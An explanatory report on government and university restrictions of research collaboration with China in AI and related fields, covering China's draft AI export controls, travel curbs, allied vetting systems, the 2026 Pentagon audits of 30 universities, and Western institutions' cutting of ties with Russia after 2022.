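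The other system rests on the State Council's 2001 regulations on technology imports and exports (*中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例*). These cover technology that crosses the border through trade, investment or "economic and technical cooperation", including trade secrets and technical services. Most technology may cross freely, but the commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of exceptions. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad and need a licence for restricted ones, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American assets.

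On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), six of the AI technologies would be prohibited exports and 17 would need a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists what they cover. Exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code and architecture of a model that meets any one of three tests:

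- its developers used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities.

By 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have passed the first test, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about a fifth of the computing power required. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had passed the second test. It is harder to predict which models would pass the third, because the draft names no ranking body and counts rankings on safety, usage and training efficiency as well as overall performance.

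Few university groups could train a model of this size, so the thresholds matter to academics mainly when they work with companies. But other entries in the draft have no such threshold. Exporters would need a licence for systems that detect AI-generated media with at least 98% accuracy, and for some tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities. They would also need one for certain models trained on important data, even if the data never leave China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point to an exception for models in which important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if the developers also meet several other conditions.

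The draft's exemption for published work is narrower than the American fundamental research exclusion. It covers AI technology already in the public domain, for example in a paper or as open-source code. The American exclusion also protects unpublished results that researchers intend to publish. If the Beijing professor had a new training method that fell under the draft, she could discuss it freely with her colleagues in Ohio once their paper was published, but perhaps not while they were still writing it.

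The Commerce Ministry has promised to soften these controls by giving exporters automatic licences in several situations, including open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards, according to etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026). They could then export almost as soon as they had reported the transfer. The ministry also promised easier treatment for some exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on these arrangements until the ministries publish the final version of the catalogue, which was still a draft in mid-November.

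Part of the October announcement is already in force. Until the new catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must register first, and exports already under way must be registered too. Registration applies when an exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or lets a foreign party take control of it. Emailing a draft paper does not obviously fall under any of these, though the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier case in which the ministry had required registration based on a draft list. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, so exporters have to judge what to report.

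The spokesperson said the controls were mainly for safety, because tools that write malicious code could help someone attack critical infrastructure and the government wants to keep AI under human control. The spokesperson also said most AI technology would remain free to export. Safety is a convincing reason to control tools that write malicious code. It is a less convincing reason for the same announcement's ban on selling certain solar cell technologies, which looks more like an effort to protect an industry in which China leads.

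### Travel: the law and the reports

Since 15 September 2026, China's commerce ministry and other central departments have had a specific power to bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken the rules on export control or technology trade and the breach may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Article 4 of the exit and entry regulation by the State Council (2026) grants this power, and the regulation sets no maximum length for a ban. The authorities must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

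Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the rules do not create a general system of exit permits. They argue that the authorities are not allowed to stop people from leaving merely because of their job or employer. But they advise companies to check, before AI researchers and other key technical staff travel, what those staff will share, and to keep written records. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore is less reassured, telling AFP that the rules give China a "wide remit" and that outsiders will know how it applies them only once there are cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

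In practice, China reportedly goes further than the regulation. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to require leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (2026)). The agencies reportedly chose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but did not need approval. In September Bloomberg reported that the requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)).

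Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to requests for comment. It is unclear how many people the limits affect. If the reports are accurate, officials are restricting people because of the work they do, which Song and Guan say the new regulation does not allow. Officials may be relying on another legal power, or on informal pressure that a founder who depends on the government's goodwill might find hard to resist.

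Travel approval is older and more routine for university scientists. The Higher Education Law puts a Communist Party committee in charge of each public university and its major decisions, which can include foreign partnerships. Staff normally need the university's permission for official trips abroad. Party and government guidance in 2016 relaxed this somewhat by separating academics' research trips from the quotas meant to limit officials' travel. The Straits Times reports that Beijing has restricted the travel of prominent university researchers for years.

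An employer's refusal to approve travel is different from an exit ban. Song and Guan explain that a public employee who travels without approval, or keeps a passport that the employer was supposed to hold, generally commits an internal disciplinary offence. Border officers can stop someone only if a competent authority has formally imposed a ban. But a professor who wants to keep her job may treat a refusal much like a ban.

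Some Chinese research groups also avoid American partners without being ordered to. The Quincy Institute reports that many Chinese researchers now see relying on such partnerships as a risk to their careers, partly because of American visa restrictions and FBI investigations. This makes it hard to tell how much of the decline in joint work comes from either government's rules.

### China's official position

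China's Commerce Ministry presents the American restrictions as discrimination. On 29 July 2026, after the Defense Department updated the Section 1286 list, the ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and asked for fair treatment of Chinese institutions, according to UDN's *上海交大、復旦都入列...美擴大科研管制*. On 19 October, the Defense Department announced that 30 American universities had ended more than 80 partnerships after security reviews, and the ministry issued a longer statement four days later. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国商务部促美方停止对中国科研机构采取歧视性措施* reports that some of these partnerships were ended as a precaution and involved institutions that were not on the list.

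In the October statement, a spokesperson accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and coercing its own research institutions into "choosing sides". The spokesperson also argued that the restrictions would weaken American science and that decoupling would harm both countries, according to Global Times' *MOFCOM slams US curbs on research ties with China, vows necessary countermeasures*. Reuters' *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* connects the statement to Moolenaar's request to expand the list.

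The ministry promised "necessary measures" both times but did not name any. Chinese state media have made similar arguments. In *Research Cooperation Threatens National Security?*, a commentary in Science and Technology Daily, Tang (2026) claims that the restrictions go far beyond what national security requires but gives no examples.

The same ministry had published its draft AI export controls only a week before the October statement. Most of China's published controls apply regardless of which foreign university the partner belongs to, while the American lists single out particular institutions. But China's rules are not entirely neutral between countries. The exit and entry regulation also lets officials refuse visas to foreigners on China's countermeasures lists, and China's science association has taken action against the NeurIPS conference. A Chinese researcher who cannot get permission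 to travel loses the collaboration, as does one whose American partner loses a grant.

### Four other systems

Other governments divide the decision differently. The table describes their main rules as adopted. Most of these rules apply to several rival countries or name no country.

| System | Who decides | On what ground | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2024 policy | Federal research funders | A sensitive subject together with a tie to a named institution | A listed sensitive subject |
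| EU recommendation of 2024, with Germany | Universities and funders; the export office for licences | The risks of the particular project | A critical technology, but no ban |
| Britain, vetting scheme | The Foreign Office | The applicant's nationality, subject and planned research | Research students in AI need clearance |
| Australia, 2020 act | The foreign minister | Harm to foreign relations or conflict with foreign policy | No special treatment |

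Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern took effect in May 2024. It lists 11 sensitive technology areas, including AI, and about 100 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The federal funders refuse a grant only if the project aims to advance a listed technology and someone working on the project has a current tie to a listed institution or receives support from one. So a Canadian team could not use a federal grant to develop a new image-recognition method with a listed Chinese university, but it could work with the same university to count fish using existing software, because that would not advance AI.

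This is narrower than the US National Science Foundation's ban, which applies to listed partners whatever the subject. It also does not cover past ties, as the SAFE Research Act would have done if Congress had not dropped it. Projects that adapt an existing model to a new use are the difficult cases, because applicants and funders may disagree about whether the work advances AI. Canada also has an older rule on research with companies, which began in 2021. In its first year, security agencies reviewed about 50 grant applications, and the main science funder refused most of them.

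**The European Union.** In May 2024 the EU Council, which represents the member governments, adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security. It asked governments to set up advice centres, funders to consider security risks before they award money, and universities to check their partners. It also asked them to judge the risks of each project without singling out countries. In 2023 the European Commission had named AI as one of four technologies with the most sensitive and immediate risks, along with advanced semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. European universities should therefore take particular care when planning AI research with China, but the recommendation does not forbid it.

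Germany leaves most decisions about foreign collaboration to its universities, and its constitution protects academic freedom. In guidance published in 2023, the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of basic research, asks applicants to weigh the risks of foreign projects but does not ban any country or institution. Because the universities decide, no central office counts the collaborations they turn down.

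German scientists must still obey EU export law, which has a narrower research exemption than American law. The EU exempts information already in the public domain and basic scientific research, meaning work that does not mainly aim at a practical goal. The American exclusion also covers applied research meant for publication. An unpublished method for guiding drones might therefore need a licence in Germany but not in the United States, provided it fell under a controlled category in both countries.

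The British government vets people rather than partnerships. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign postgraduates and researchers need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa to work on certain subjects. For research students, these subjects include computer science and AI. The scheme began in 2007 to stop the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and the government later extended it to advanced conventional military technology and to researchers who are not students. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other friendly countries do not need a certificate.

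Refusals rose steeply after the scheme expanded. The Foreign Office turned down 13 people in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures it gave the Guardian. It did not break these down by nationality, but figures from individual university departments suggested that more than half of those refused were Chinese. It is also unclear how many were in AI. The government had meanwhile widened both the grounds for refusal and the group of people who needed a certificate, so the rise does not show that applicants had become more dangerous.

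The certificate requirement applies only to people who want to come to Britain. A computer scientist in London can write a paper with a colleague in Shanghai without having the Foreign Office vet them, although export law may still apply.

Australia's Foreign Relations (State and Territory Arrangements) Act 2020 requires public universities to notify the foreign minister of agreements with foreign governments, and lets the minister cancel any that harm Australia's foreign relations or conflict with its foreign policy. It also covers agreements with foreign universities that lack autonomy from their government, for example because members of the ruling party must hold most seats on the governing body. This includes many Chinese universities. The minister does not need to show that an agreement risks leaking technology.

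The first four agreements cancelled, in April 2021, were all made by the state of Victoria, not by universities, and two were under China's Belt and Road Initiative. The power may still discourage universities from signing agreements, which a count of cancellations would not show. The act does not single out AI, and it does not affect professors who write a paper together without an agreement between their universities. Australia regulates the technology itself through separate export laws, which it tightened in 2024.

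### Country, institution or subject

A ban by country is the easiest restriction to apply, because a university needs to know only where the partner is, but it also blocks the largest amount of harmless work. The White House's proposed grant rule would come close to such a ban for China. Most allied countries' rules avoid one, although many European governments cut institutional ties with Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

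A list of institutions is more selective, but it bars a listed university's rice researchers along with its missile designers. Lists also differ between countries, so the same Chinese laboratory may be barred in one and acceptable in another. Restricting by subject avoids both problems but is hard for AI, which researchers now use in nearly every science. Canada's approach applies only when both the subject and the institution are listed. It seems the most proportionate of these because it doesn't restrict the rice researchers or most people who merely use AI, but it allows a sensitive project with an unlisted university unless other rules prevent it.

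Differences between countries' rules leave ways around an American ban. A Chinese student who cannot get an American visa may apply to Toronto or Munich instead. A German group can use its own money to work with a Chinese university on the Section 1286 list, publish the results and discuss them with American colleagues. The Americans would then learn from the Chinese university's work without collaborating with it. If they joined the project, the American funding rules could apply.

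Export controls are harder to avoid by going through a third country. American law also restricts re-exports, so a British university that receives controlled American technology may need an American licence before passing it on to Beijing. China's catalogue applies to technology leaving China for any country, so a professor in Beijing would gain nothing by sending a controlled method to Munich first. An indirect route works best for published research, which is already largely exempt from both governments' export rules.

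## How do universities decide which ties to cut?

American universities make most of these decisions themselves. Congress and the funding agencies limit what federal money may pay for, but a university administrator usually signs the letter that ends a partnership. Professors have some say in which projects start but very little in which agreements end. Since 2024, universities have closed joint institutes, degree programmes and student exchanges with Chinese partners, mostly after pressure from Congress or the Defense Department. The universities say that several of those programmes involved no research.

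### Who holds power

A university's governing board of trustees or regents has the final authority. It appoints the president and is responsible for the university's finances, but it rarely reviews individual research projects. In March 2025, nearly 800 Harvard professors wrote to the university's two governing boards to ask that Harvard resist the Trump administration's demands, according to *Federal agencies reviewing nearly $9 billion in contracts, grants with Harvard* (Winter and Roy, 2025).

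The president deals with Congress and decides on large partnerships, while the provost, the chief academic officer, usually handles degree programmes and exchanges. The general counsel, the university's top lawyer, formally only advises. But a president who approves a project against written legal advice will find the decision hard to defend if something goes wrong, so a lawyer's doubts may be enough to stop it. The research security office checks partners against restriction lists and keeps the records. Its staff can delay a request by asking for more information.

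The department knows the science best. Its head can judge whether a project is worth doing and whether a method has obvious military uses, but normally cannot sign a contract for the university. The faculty senate, an elected body of professors, has real influence over courses and degrees, but the university president is generally free to ignore its resolutions on foreign partnerships. American university presidents depend on federal money, though they don't answer to a party committee as presidents of Chinese public universities do.

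Administrators control formal ties much more tightly than individual contact, because federal grants go to the university rather than to the professor, and only certain officials may sign agreements.

### One request, from disclosure to decision

Suppose the professor in Ohio proposes a two-year project with a university laboratory in Beijing to train a model to find cracks in bridges from drone photographs. The laboratory would supply the photographs and send a doctoral student to Ohio for six months. A Chinese drone company would pay for part of the work, and the professor wants to charge some of his time to an NSF grant.

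He first has to tell the university about all of this, along with any other foreign positions or support. A disclosure mistake can be expensive even if the research is harmless. In August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had failed to disclose employees' affiliations with Chinese institutions on NASA and NSF projects, according to Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). If the drone company's payments are large enough, the university must also report them under Section 117, the foreign-gift law.

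The research security office then checks every name against the lists. Software can do the first search in seconds, but someone has to work out whether each match is the same organisation, because a Chinese laboratory may use several English names or belong to a larger institution that is on a list. The Beijing university and its laboratory are on none of the lists, but the drone company is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so the professor has to drop either the company or the NSF grant. Paying for his time some other way wouldn't help, because the NSF's new policy also forbids senior researchers from taking support from a listed entity while they hold an award.

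If the search finds nothing, the reviewers still have to consider the project itself. *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations* (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026) says universities should bring together lawyers, academic leaders and the staff who handle grants, export controls, cybersecurity and technology transfer. For the bridge project, these people would ask whether both sides are free to publish, who will own the model, whether any of the software falls under export controls, and which other projects the visiting student could see. The Beijing laboratory may need its government's clearance to send detailed photographs of bridges abroad.

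In April 2019, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a process for judging such cases project by project, which a list cannot do. Projects involving China, Russia or Saudi Arabia would be reviewed beyond the checks that all MIT's international projects receive. Reviewers were to consider intellectual property, export controls, data security, economic competitiveness, national security and human rights. If they found an elevated risk, the professor would work with administrators on a plan to manage it. A group of senior officials, including the vice president for research and the general counsel, would consider whether the project could go ahead.

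The reviewers in Ohio can approve the project, attach conditions or refuse it. Conditions seem the sensible choice here. If the professor gives up the drone company's money, he can use the NSF grant, since neither the Beijing university nor its laboratory is listed. The visiting student can work on computers that have no connection to the department's defence projects, and the office can recheck the lists every few months. The reviewers need to word the conditions carefully, because the project could lose its fundamental research exclusion if they promised a sponsor to keep Chinese nationals off part of the work.

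If the Beijing university were on the Section 1286 list, the professor could not use defence or NSF money. A senior defence official can waive the Defense Department's ban case by case, but only if the waiver serves US national security interests, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). A project on bridge cracks would be unlikely to qualify. He could still look for private money, and the research would probably be legal, but many universities might refuse to allow it anyway.

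### Why universities refuse more than the law requires

An institution over-complies when it refuses activity that the law permits, because it fears penalties or is unsure where the law stops. Universities have a strong incentive to do this because a project mostly benefits one professor, a few students and their partners, while any trouble it causes may harm the whole university.

Suppose the Ohio university receives $400 million a year in federal research money and values the bridge project at $200,000. If its president thinks approving the project carries more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing a year's federal money, refusing looks like the better choice. These figures are invented, but real disputes have involved even larger sums. In 2025 federal agencies began reviewing $8.7 billion in grants to Harvard and its affiliates over the university's response to antisemitism, as Winter and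 Roy report. The government had already revoked $400 million from Columbia University, which then changed its policies. Neither dispute was about China, but both gave administrators elsewhere good reason to believe the government would use research money as leverage.

The risk from a single project with a Chinese partner is probably much smaller than universities fear. According to Mondaq, Congress barred the Defense Department from awarding a grant for the specific purpose of fundamental research with a listed institution or its employees, so a professor's privately funded project should not endanger a colleague's defence grant. The department's guidance on reviewing proposals is also fairly mild. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026) explains that officials must use this guidance to judge the risks of projects they have selected for possible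 funding. The guidance tells them that co-authorship alone is not sufficient cause to deny funding, so a university that turns down a project only because the professor once wrote a paper with someone in Beijing is applying a stricter standard than the department does.

But the department has also called collaboration with listed institutions a "compliance risk", and a cautious lawyer will probably pay more attention to that warning than to the guidance.

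American law has also penalised whole universities. The 2021 defence authorisation act barred the Pentagon from funding universities that hosted a Confucius Institute, a Chinese government-backed centre for language and culture, even if the institute had no connection with the funded research. Military Times' *School researching hypersonic weapons closes China-linked institute* (2023) reports that Alfred University in New York, which had a $13.5 million contract for army research on materials for hypersonic missiles, closed its institute after a House committee said it would investigate. By then more than 100 American colleges had closed theirs or were doing so.

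Foreign gifts add another risk. Section 117's own penalties are fairly light. The government can get a court order requiring a university to report, and can recover the cost of the investigation if the failure was knowing or wilful. In April 2025, however, Trump ordered agencies to have universities certify that they comply with Section 117 and any other applicable rules on disclosing foreign funding, and declared these certifications "material" under the False Claims Act. An unreported gift could therefore lead to a much larger claim over research grants, according to Mondaq's *How Universities Can Prepare For The New Higher Education Act Section 117*.

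The Education Department opened 19 investigations under Section 117 in Trump's first term and none under Biden. In 2025 it opened three more and reopened another. In its new letters to universities, the department also asks about export controls and undisclosed support for researchers. A question about a donation can therefore turn into a review of the university's research ties, which is easier to answer if the university has fewer foreign agreements.

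Administrators often have to decide quickly. New Jersey's higher education office, OSHE (2025), told the state's universities to expect about 14 days to answer federal requests for documents or testimony about foreign collaborations. On 8 July 2025, the University of Tennessee received a letter from a House committee asking about its agreement with the China Scholarship Council, which pays for Chinese students to study abroad. The committee wanted answers by 22 July. The provost ended the agreement on 10 July, according to Campus Reform's *UT Knoxville ends deal after Congress flags China-linked scholarship program*. Three students were in Tennessee under the agreement, and the university was still assessing how the decision would affect them.

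Administrators also have a personal incentive to refuse projects. Refusing a harmless one brings a complaint from one professor, but if they approve a project that later appears in a congressional report, the university's president may have to explain it in public.

### What central review can catch

Some refusals are justified rather than over-compliant, because a university's central office may have information that researchers lack. A professor may know the science very well but know little about who owns the partner's laboratory. The central office may also notice that five departments are each dealing with the same Chinese institute without knowing about the others.

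Walter de Heer, a Georgia Tech professor, led a project with a research centre in Tianjin that announced the first functional graphene semiconductor in January 2024. Four months later Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, asked Georgia Tech to explain the collaboration. He pointed out that Tianjin University had been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2020 and the centre was affiliated with a company whose subsidiaries supply the Chinese military. It is hard to expect a scientist to trace the subsidiaries of a partner's corporate affiliates.

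De Heer replied that all the results were public and that the project had passed extensive legal reviews, according to Reuters' *US Committee Targets Georgia Tech’s Alleged Ties to Chinese Military Linked Research* (2024). He said only one student in Atlanta had received money from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which does more than 90% of its research for the Defense Department and the military. The university said the institute had not collaborated with Tianjin University or funded it. Both statements may be true, but the published paper credited the institute for its support. With a better central record of who was paying for what, the university might have noticed this before Congress did.

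The case also supports the professors' side. The project had passed legal review but still drew Moolenaar's letter, and de Heer could not find American funding to continue.

*Pentagon Orders Universities to Cut Ties With Chinese Military*, an article from the conservative membership organisation AMAC, makes the security case for tighter review. It cites an August 2026 study in which the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute examined 98 Chinese military laboratories and their contacts with foreign universities, companies and researchers. The contacts ranged from lectures to joint research and long-term partnerships. A review is useful only if it treats a joint laboratory as more worrying than a lecture.

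Braverman and colleagues, lawyers who advise universities, also warn against ending foreign ties automatically. They recommend that universities classify the risks, change or end relationships where necessary, and record their reasons for keeping the safer ones. This would help the bridge project. A university that refused every project with a listed name attached would have rejected it because of the drone company.

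### The joint institutes

Several American universities closed joint institutes or teaching programmes in 2024 and 2025. The table compares six of these universities.

| University and partner | Who pressed | Who announced or decided | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech, with Tianjin University | House China committee | The university, in 2024 | Allowed to finish |
| Berkeley, with Tsinghua University | House China committee | The university | Unclear |
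| Michigan, with Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Moolenaar | President Santa Ono, in January 2025 | Allowed to finish |
| Oakland, with three Chinese universities | Moolenaar and Representative Tim Walberg | The university, in early 2025 | Unclear |
| Eastern Michigan, with Guangxi and Beibu Gulf universities | Moolenaar and Walberg | President James Smith, in May 2025 | Help to finish elsewhere; none at Guangxi |
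| Detroit Mercy, with Chinese universities | Moolenaar and Walberg | President Donald Taylor, in 2025 | Help to finish |

Georgia Tech and Berkeley both had ventures in Shenzhen, China. Berkeley withdrew from its partnership after a House report on joint institutes, but the Trump administration later investigated whether it had properly reported foreign gifts and contracts connected with Tsinghua. A university that ends a partnership can still be liable for how it handled it.

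Michigan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded their joint institute in 2006. Its programmes brought more than 150 students a year from Shanghai to Michigan, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *U-M Ends Partnership with Chinese University*. In October 2024 prosecutors charged five Chinese students from the joint programme with lying to investigators and trying to cover their tracks after an incident the previous summer near Camp Grayling, a military site where thousands of people had gathered for exercises. Moolenaar then asked Michigan to close the institute, citing Shanghai Jiao Tong's military research.

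President Ono told Moolenaar in January 2025 that the university had completed a thorough review and begun a six-month process to end the partnership, according to Newsday's *University of Michigan to end partnership with a Chinese university*. The students' case may have made closure more urgent, but it was not evidence that the institute had leaked research. Moolenaar made that allegation separately, saying the partnership had helped China with rocket fuel and with imaging that finds flaws in military equipment.

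In February 2025 Moolenaar and Walberg asked the other three universities in the table, all in Michigan, to end their partnerships. All three agreed within months. Higher Ed Dive's *Eastern Michigan University to cut ties with Chinese colleges amid lawmaker push* reports that the presidents of Eastern Michigan and Detroit Mercy said their programmes involved only teaching, with no research or technology transfer, and used publicly available course content. If the presidents were right, these two universities gave up lawful teaching that carried little security risk.

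That argument is weaker for some other programmes. The House Select Committee on the CCP objected to a dual degree in aircraft power engineering between Southern Illinois University Carbondale and Shenyang Aerospace University. According to the committee, a Chinese state aircraft maker that builds stealth fighters supervises the Shenyang university. Even a programme that only teaches could help the Chinese military if it trains engineers for such a company.

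It is less clear what happened to the staff of the closed programmes. Most students have been promised that they can finish, but those who finish at another institution may not get the degree they signed up for.

Other governments sometimes openly make these decisions for universities. Australia's foreign minister cited national security in closing a joint science college run by the Australian National University and Shandong University. The college opened in 2022 with 61 students and had room for 1,200, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). In August 2026 it was unclear whether enrolled students could complete their degrees. In September Britain ordered its universities to stop working with the China General Technology Research Institute, which British security services believe is a front for espionage. China denies this. Universities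 have less freedom under such orders, but they don't have to guess which ties to cut.

### The 2026 audits

On 17 August 2026 the Department of War (2026) announced that it had ordered 30 American universities to review their academic, financial and research ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list and organisations linked to "rebranded" Confucius Institutes. The universities had to assess whether they had exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and adopt strict plans to reduce the risk, including ending "problematic" partnerships. They had until 31 August to report what they had found and done, and they risked losing eligibility for future federal research funding.

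The order went well beyond the funding ban that Congress passed. It applied to teaching and financial ties as well as research, and the threat seemed to extend to other agencies' money. The department has not published the letters it sent, and its statement does not define "problematic". Braverman and colleagues advised the universities to find out what legal authority the department had for the request.

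The department did not name the 30 universities either, but a US official gave their names to MeriTalk for *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions*. They included Harvard, MIT, Berkeley and Johns Hopkins, along with much smaller institutions such as Drake University in Iowa and Northeastern State University in Oklahoma. Physics World reports that the department did not explain why it chose them.

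Universities objected to the implication that they had done something wrong. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, said the council had helped the government create the first version of the list and that most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on it. She worried that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities’ partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). The American Association of University Professors and the American Federation of Teachers also criticised the order for putting universities under political pressure, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *Đại học Mỹ thu hẹp hợp tác với Trung Quốc*.

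On 19 October the department declared the audits a success, saying that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" their relationships with listed entities and that the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* reprints the statement. The department did not define these actions, saying only that they included ending relationships with listed entities and "precautionary terminations" involving entities not on the list. It gave no figure for either group, and neither did the press reports that The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026) compared.

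Virginia Tech's letter to the department gives a better idea of what the phrase may cover. The university ran a joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University in China. It had decided in 2025 to wind the programme down and had stopped admitting students, but those already enrolled could continue until 2029. After the audit, it moved the end date up to the end of the current academic year. It is unclear what will happen to those still enrolled. Virginia Tech had introduced security briefings for professors before and after visits to Xidian during the programme's remaining time, according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push*.

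The department had also flagged Virginia Tech's ties with Shandong University, which was added to the Section 1286 list in July 2026. Virginia Tech replied that active collaboration had ended in 2019 and that recent joint papers came from that earlier work. If so, a count of recent papers would have wrongly suggested that the collaboration was continuing. It is unclear whether the department counted this as one of the 80 actions.

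Oklahoma State University is a clearer example of over-compliance. It had two agreements with Fudan University in Shanghai, one for a graduate degree in hotel and tourism management and one for student exchange. It told the department that neither involved export-controlled research or defence funding, so neither risked leaking such information. It ended both anyway, out of extreme caution, along with its agreements with Sun Yat-sen University. The Washington Post found these details in papers from 17 of the 30 universities, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. Most of the 17 said they had decided to end the ties before the department wrote to them, or that the ties involved no sensitive technology.

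The figure of 80 therefore probably overstates how much the audits changed, and it is a poor measure of how much danger they removed. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, claimed it had gone "30-for-30" in working with universities to end relationships with "malign foreign entities". But six of the 17 universities told the department that they planned to keep at least some ties with Chinese universities. Those plans may still be consistent with the official statement, because a university can mitigate a risk without ending the relationship, and some of those partners may not be on the list.

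Joseph Jewell, the department's assistant secretary for science and technology, praised seven universities, including Virginia Tech and Oklahoma State, for not "settling for minimum compliance". Other universities will reasonably conclude that minimum compliance may not be enough to satisfy the funder.

Southern Illinois University Carbondale at first saw no need to cut ties after a Pentagon official asked it to review its links with nine Chinese entities. It later ended an agreement with Shenyang Aerospace University at the Pentagon's insistence. Drake University said in September that the government had raised concerns about its joint degree with Qingdao University, which Drake said was not on the list. The October statement did not indicate that any of the 30 universities would lose defence funding, but the Pentagon said it would continue assessing those that kept problematic relationships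 with listed entities.

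## What happens to working relations between scientists when formal ties are cut?

Scientists often keep publishing together for years after their institutions have cut ties. Russia is the clearest case, because Western institutions ended many formal ties within days of the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and published their decisions. Most restricted institutional ties and funding but left individual contact partly open. Western scientists still write papers with colleagues in Russia, but it is unclear how much of this is new work. The evidence is not specific to AI, and the institutions acted to condemn a war rather than to protect a technology.

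### What German institutions and MIT ended

Germany acted first in Europe. The day after the invasion, the Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany (2022) recommended in *Solidarity with partners in Ukraine* that its members freeze academic cooperation with Russian state institutions and businesses, hold no joint events, start no new projects and make sure German research money no longer benefited Russia. Each organisation had to decide for itself whether to follow these recommendations.

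On 8 March, the German Research Foundation (DFG) barred German groups in jointly funded projects from exchanging data, samples or equipment with their Russian partners, according to its *Information Regarding German-Russian Proposals and Cooperation Projects* (2022). German groups also had to cancel trips to Russia and joint workshops, even in projects without Russian money. But the DFG kept paying for the German half of each project, and Russian guests already in Germany could finish their visits. A chemist in Munich analysing samples from Novosibirsk could therefore keep working on the samples she had, but could not ask for more.

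This affected a lot of work. The DFG had spent €110 million on more than 300 German-Russian projects in the previous three years, Science|Business reported at the time. German universities also suspended their joint projects, exchanges and degree programmes with Russia. Before the war, 214 of them had 970 partnerships with Russian institutions, according to the German Rectors' Conference page *Consequences for German-Russian Higher Education Cooperation*.

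The conference's president, Peter-André Alt, nevertheless urged German researchers "not to cut ties" with individual Russians, many of whom opposed Vladimir Putin. He said they could still do private research together outside the funded projects. "Joint papers are possible, definitely," he told Science|Business. The German Research Ombudsman (2022), which advises on good scientific practice, said authors had to name colleagues working in Russia who had contributed to a paper, because leaving them out would break the rules of good practice. A German scientist whose project stopped in March 2022 could therefore follow official advice and still publish with a Russian co-author in 2023.

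On 25 February 2022, MIT gave notice that it was ending its joint programme with the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), according to MIT (2022). MIT had helped to set up Skoltech, a research university in Moscow, more than a decade earlier. The two were running nine three-year research projects that had begun in mid-2020. Skoltech said each side would decide whether to keep supporting them, according to Interfax's *MIT, Skoltech terminate cooperation over Ukrainian situation* (2022). MIT promised to help students on these projects finish their research, as Asian Lite's *MIT severs ties with Russian school after Ukraine invasion* (2022) reports.

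MIT's notice ended its programme with Skoltech but did not forbid professors to write to friends there. In August 2022, the US government imposed sanctions that generally bar Americans from dealing with Skoltech. American scientists then had to ask a lawyer about contacts that MIT's decision had not affected.

### CERN and the institute in Dubna

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took much longer to cut its ties. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked there before the invasion. In March 2022 CERN suspended exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and stopped admitting new people from Russian institutions. In December 2023 its council, which represents the member governments, decided to let the cooperation agreement with Russia expire. CERN (2023) announced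 that all relations with Russian institutions would end on 30 November 2024.

CERN's resolution excluded scientists based on their employer, not their nationality. It did not affect "scientists of Russian nationality affiliated with other institutes", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. A physicist from Moscow could stay if she found a job at an Italian university, while an Italian working for a Moscow institute could not.

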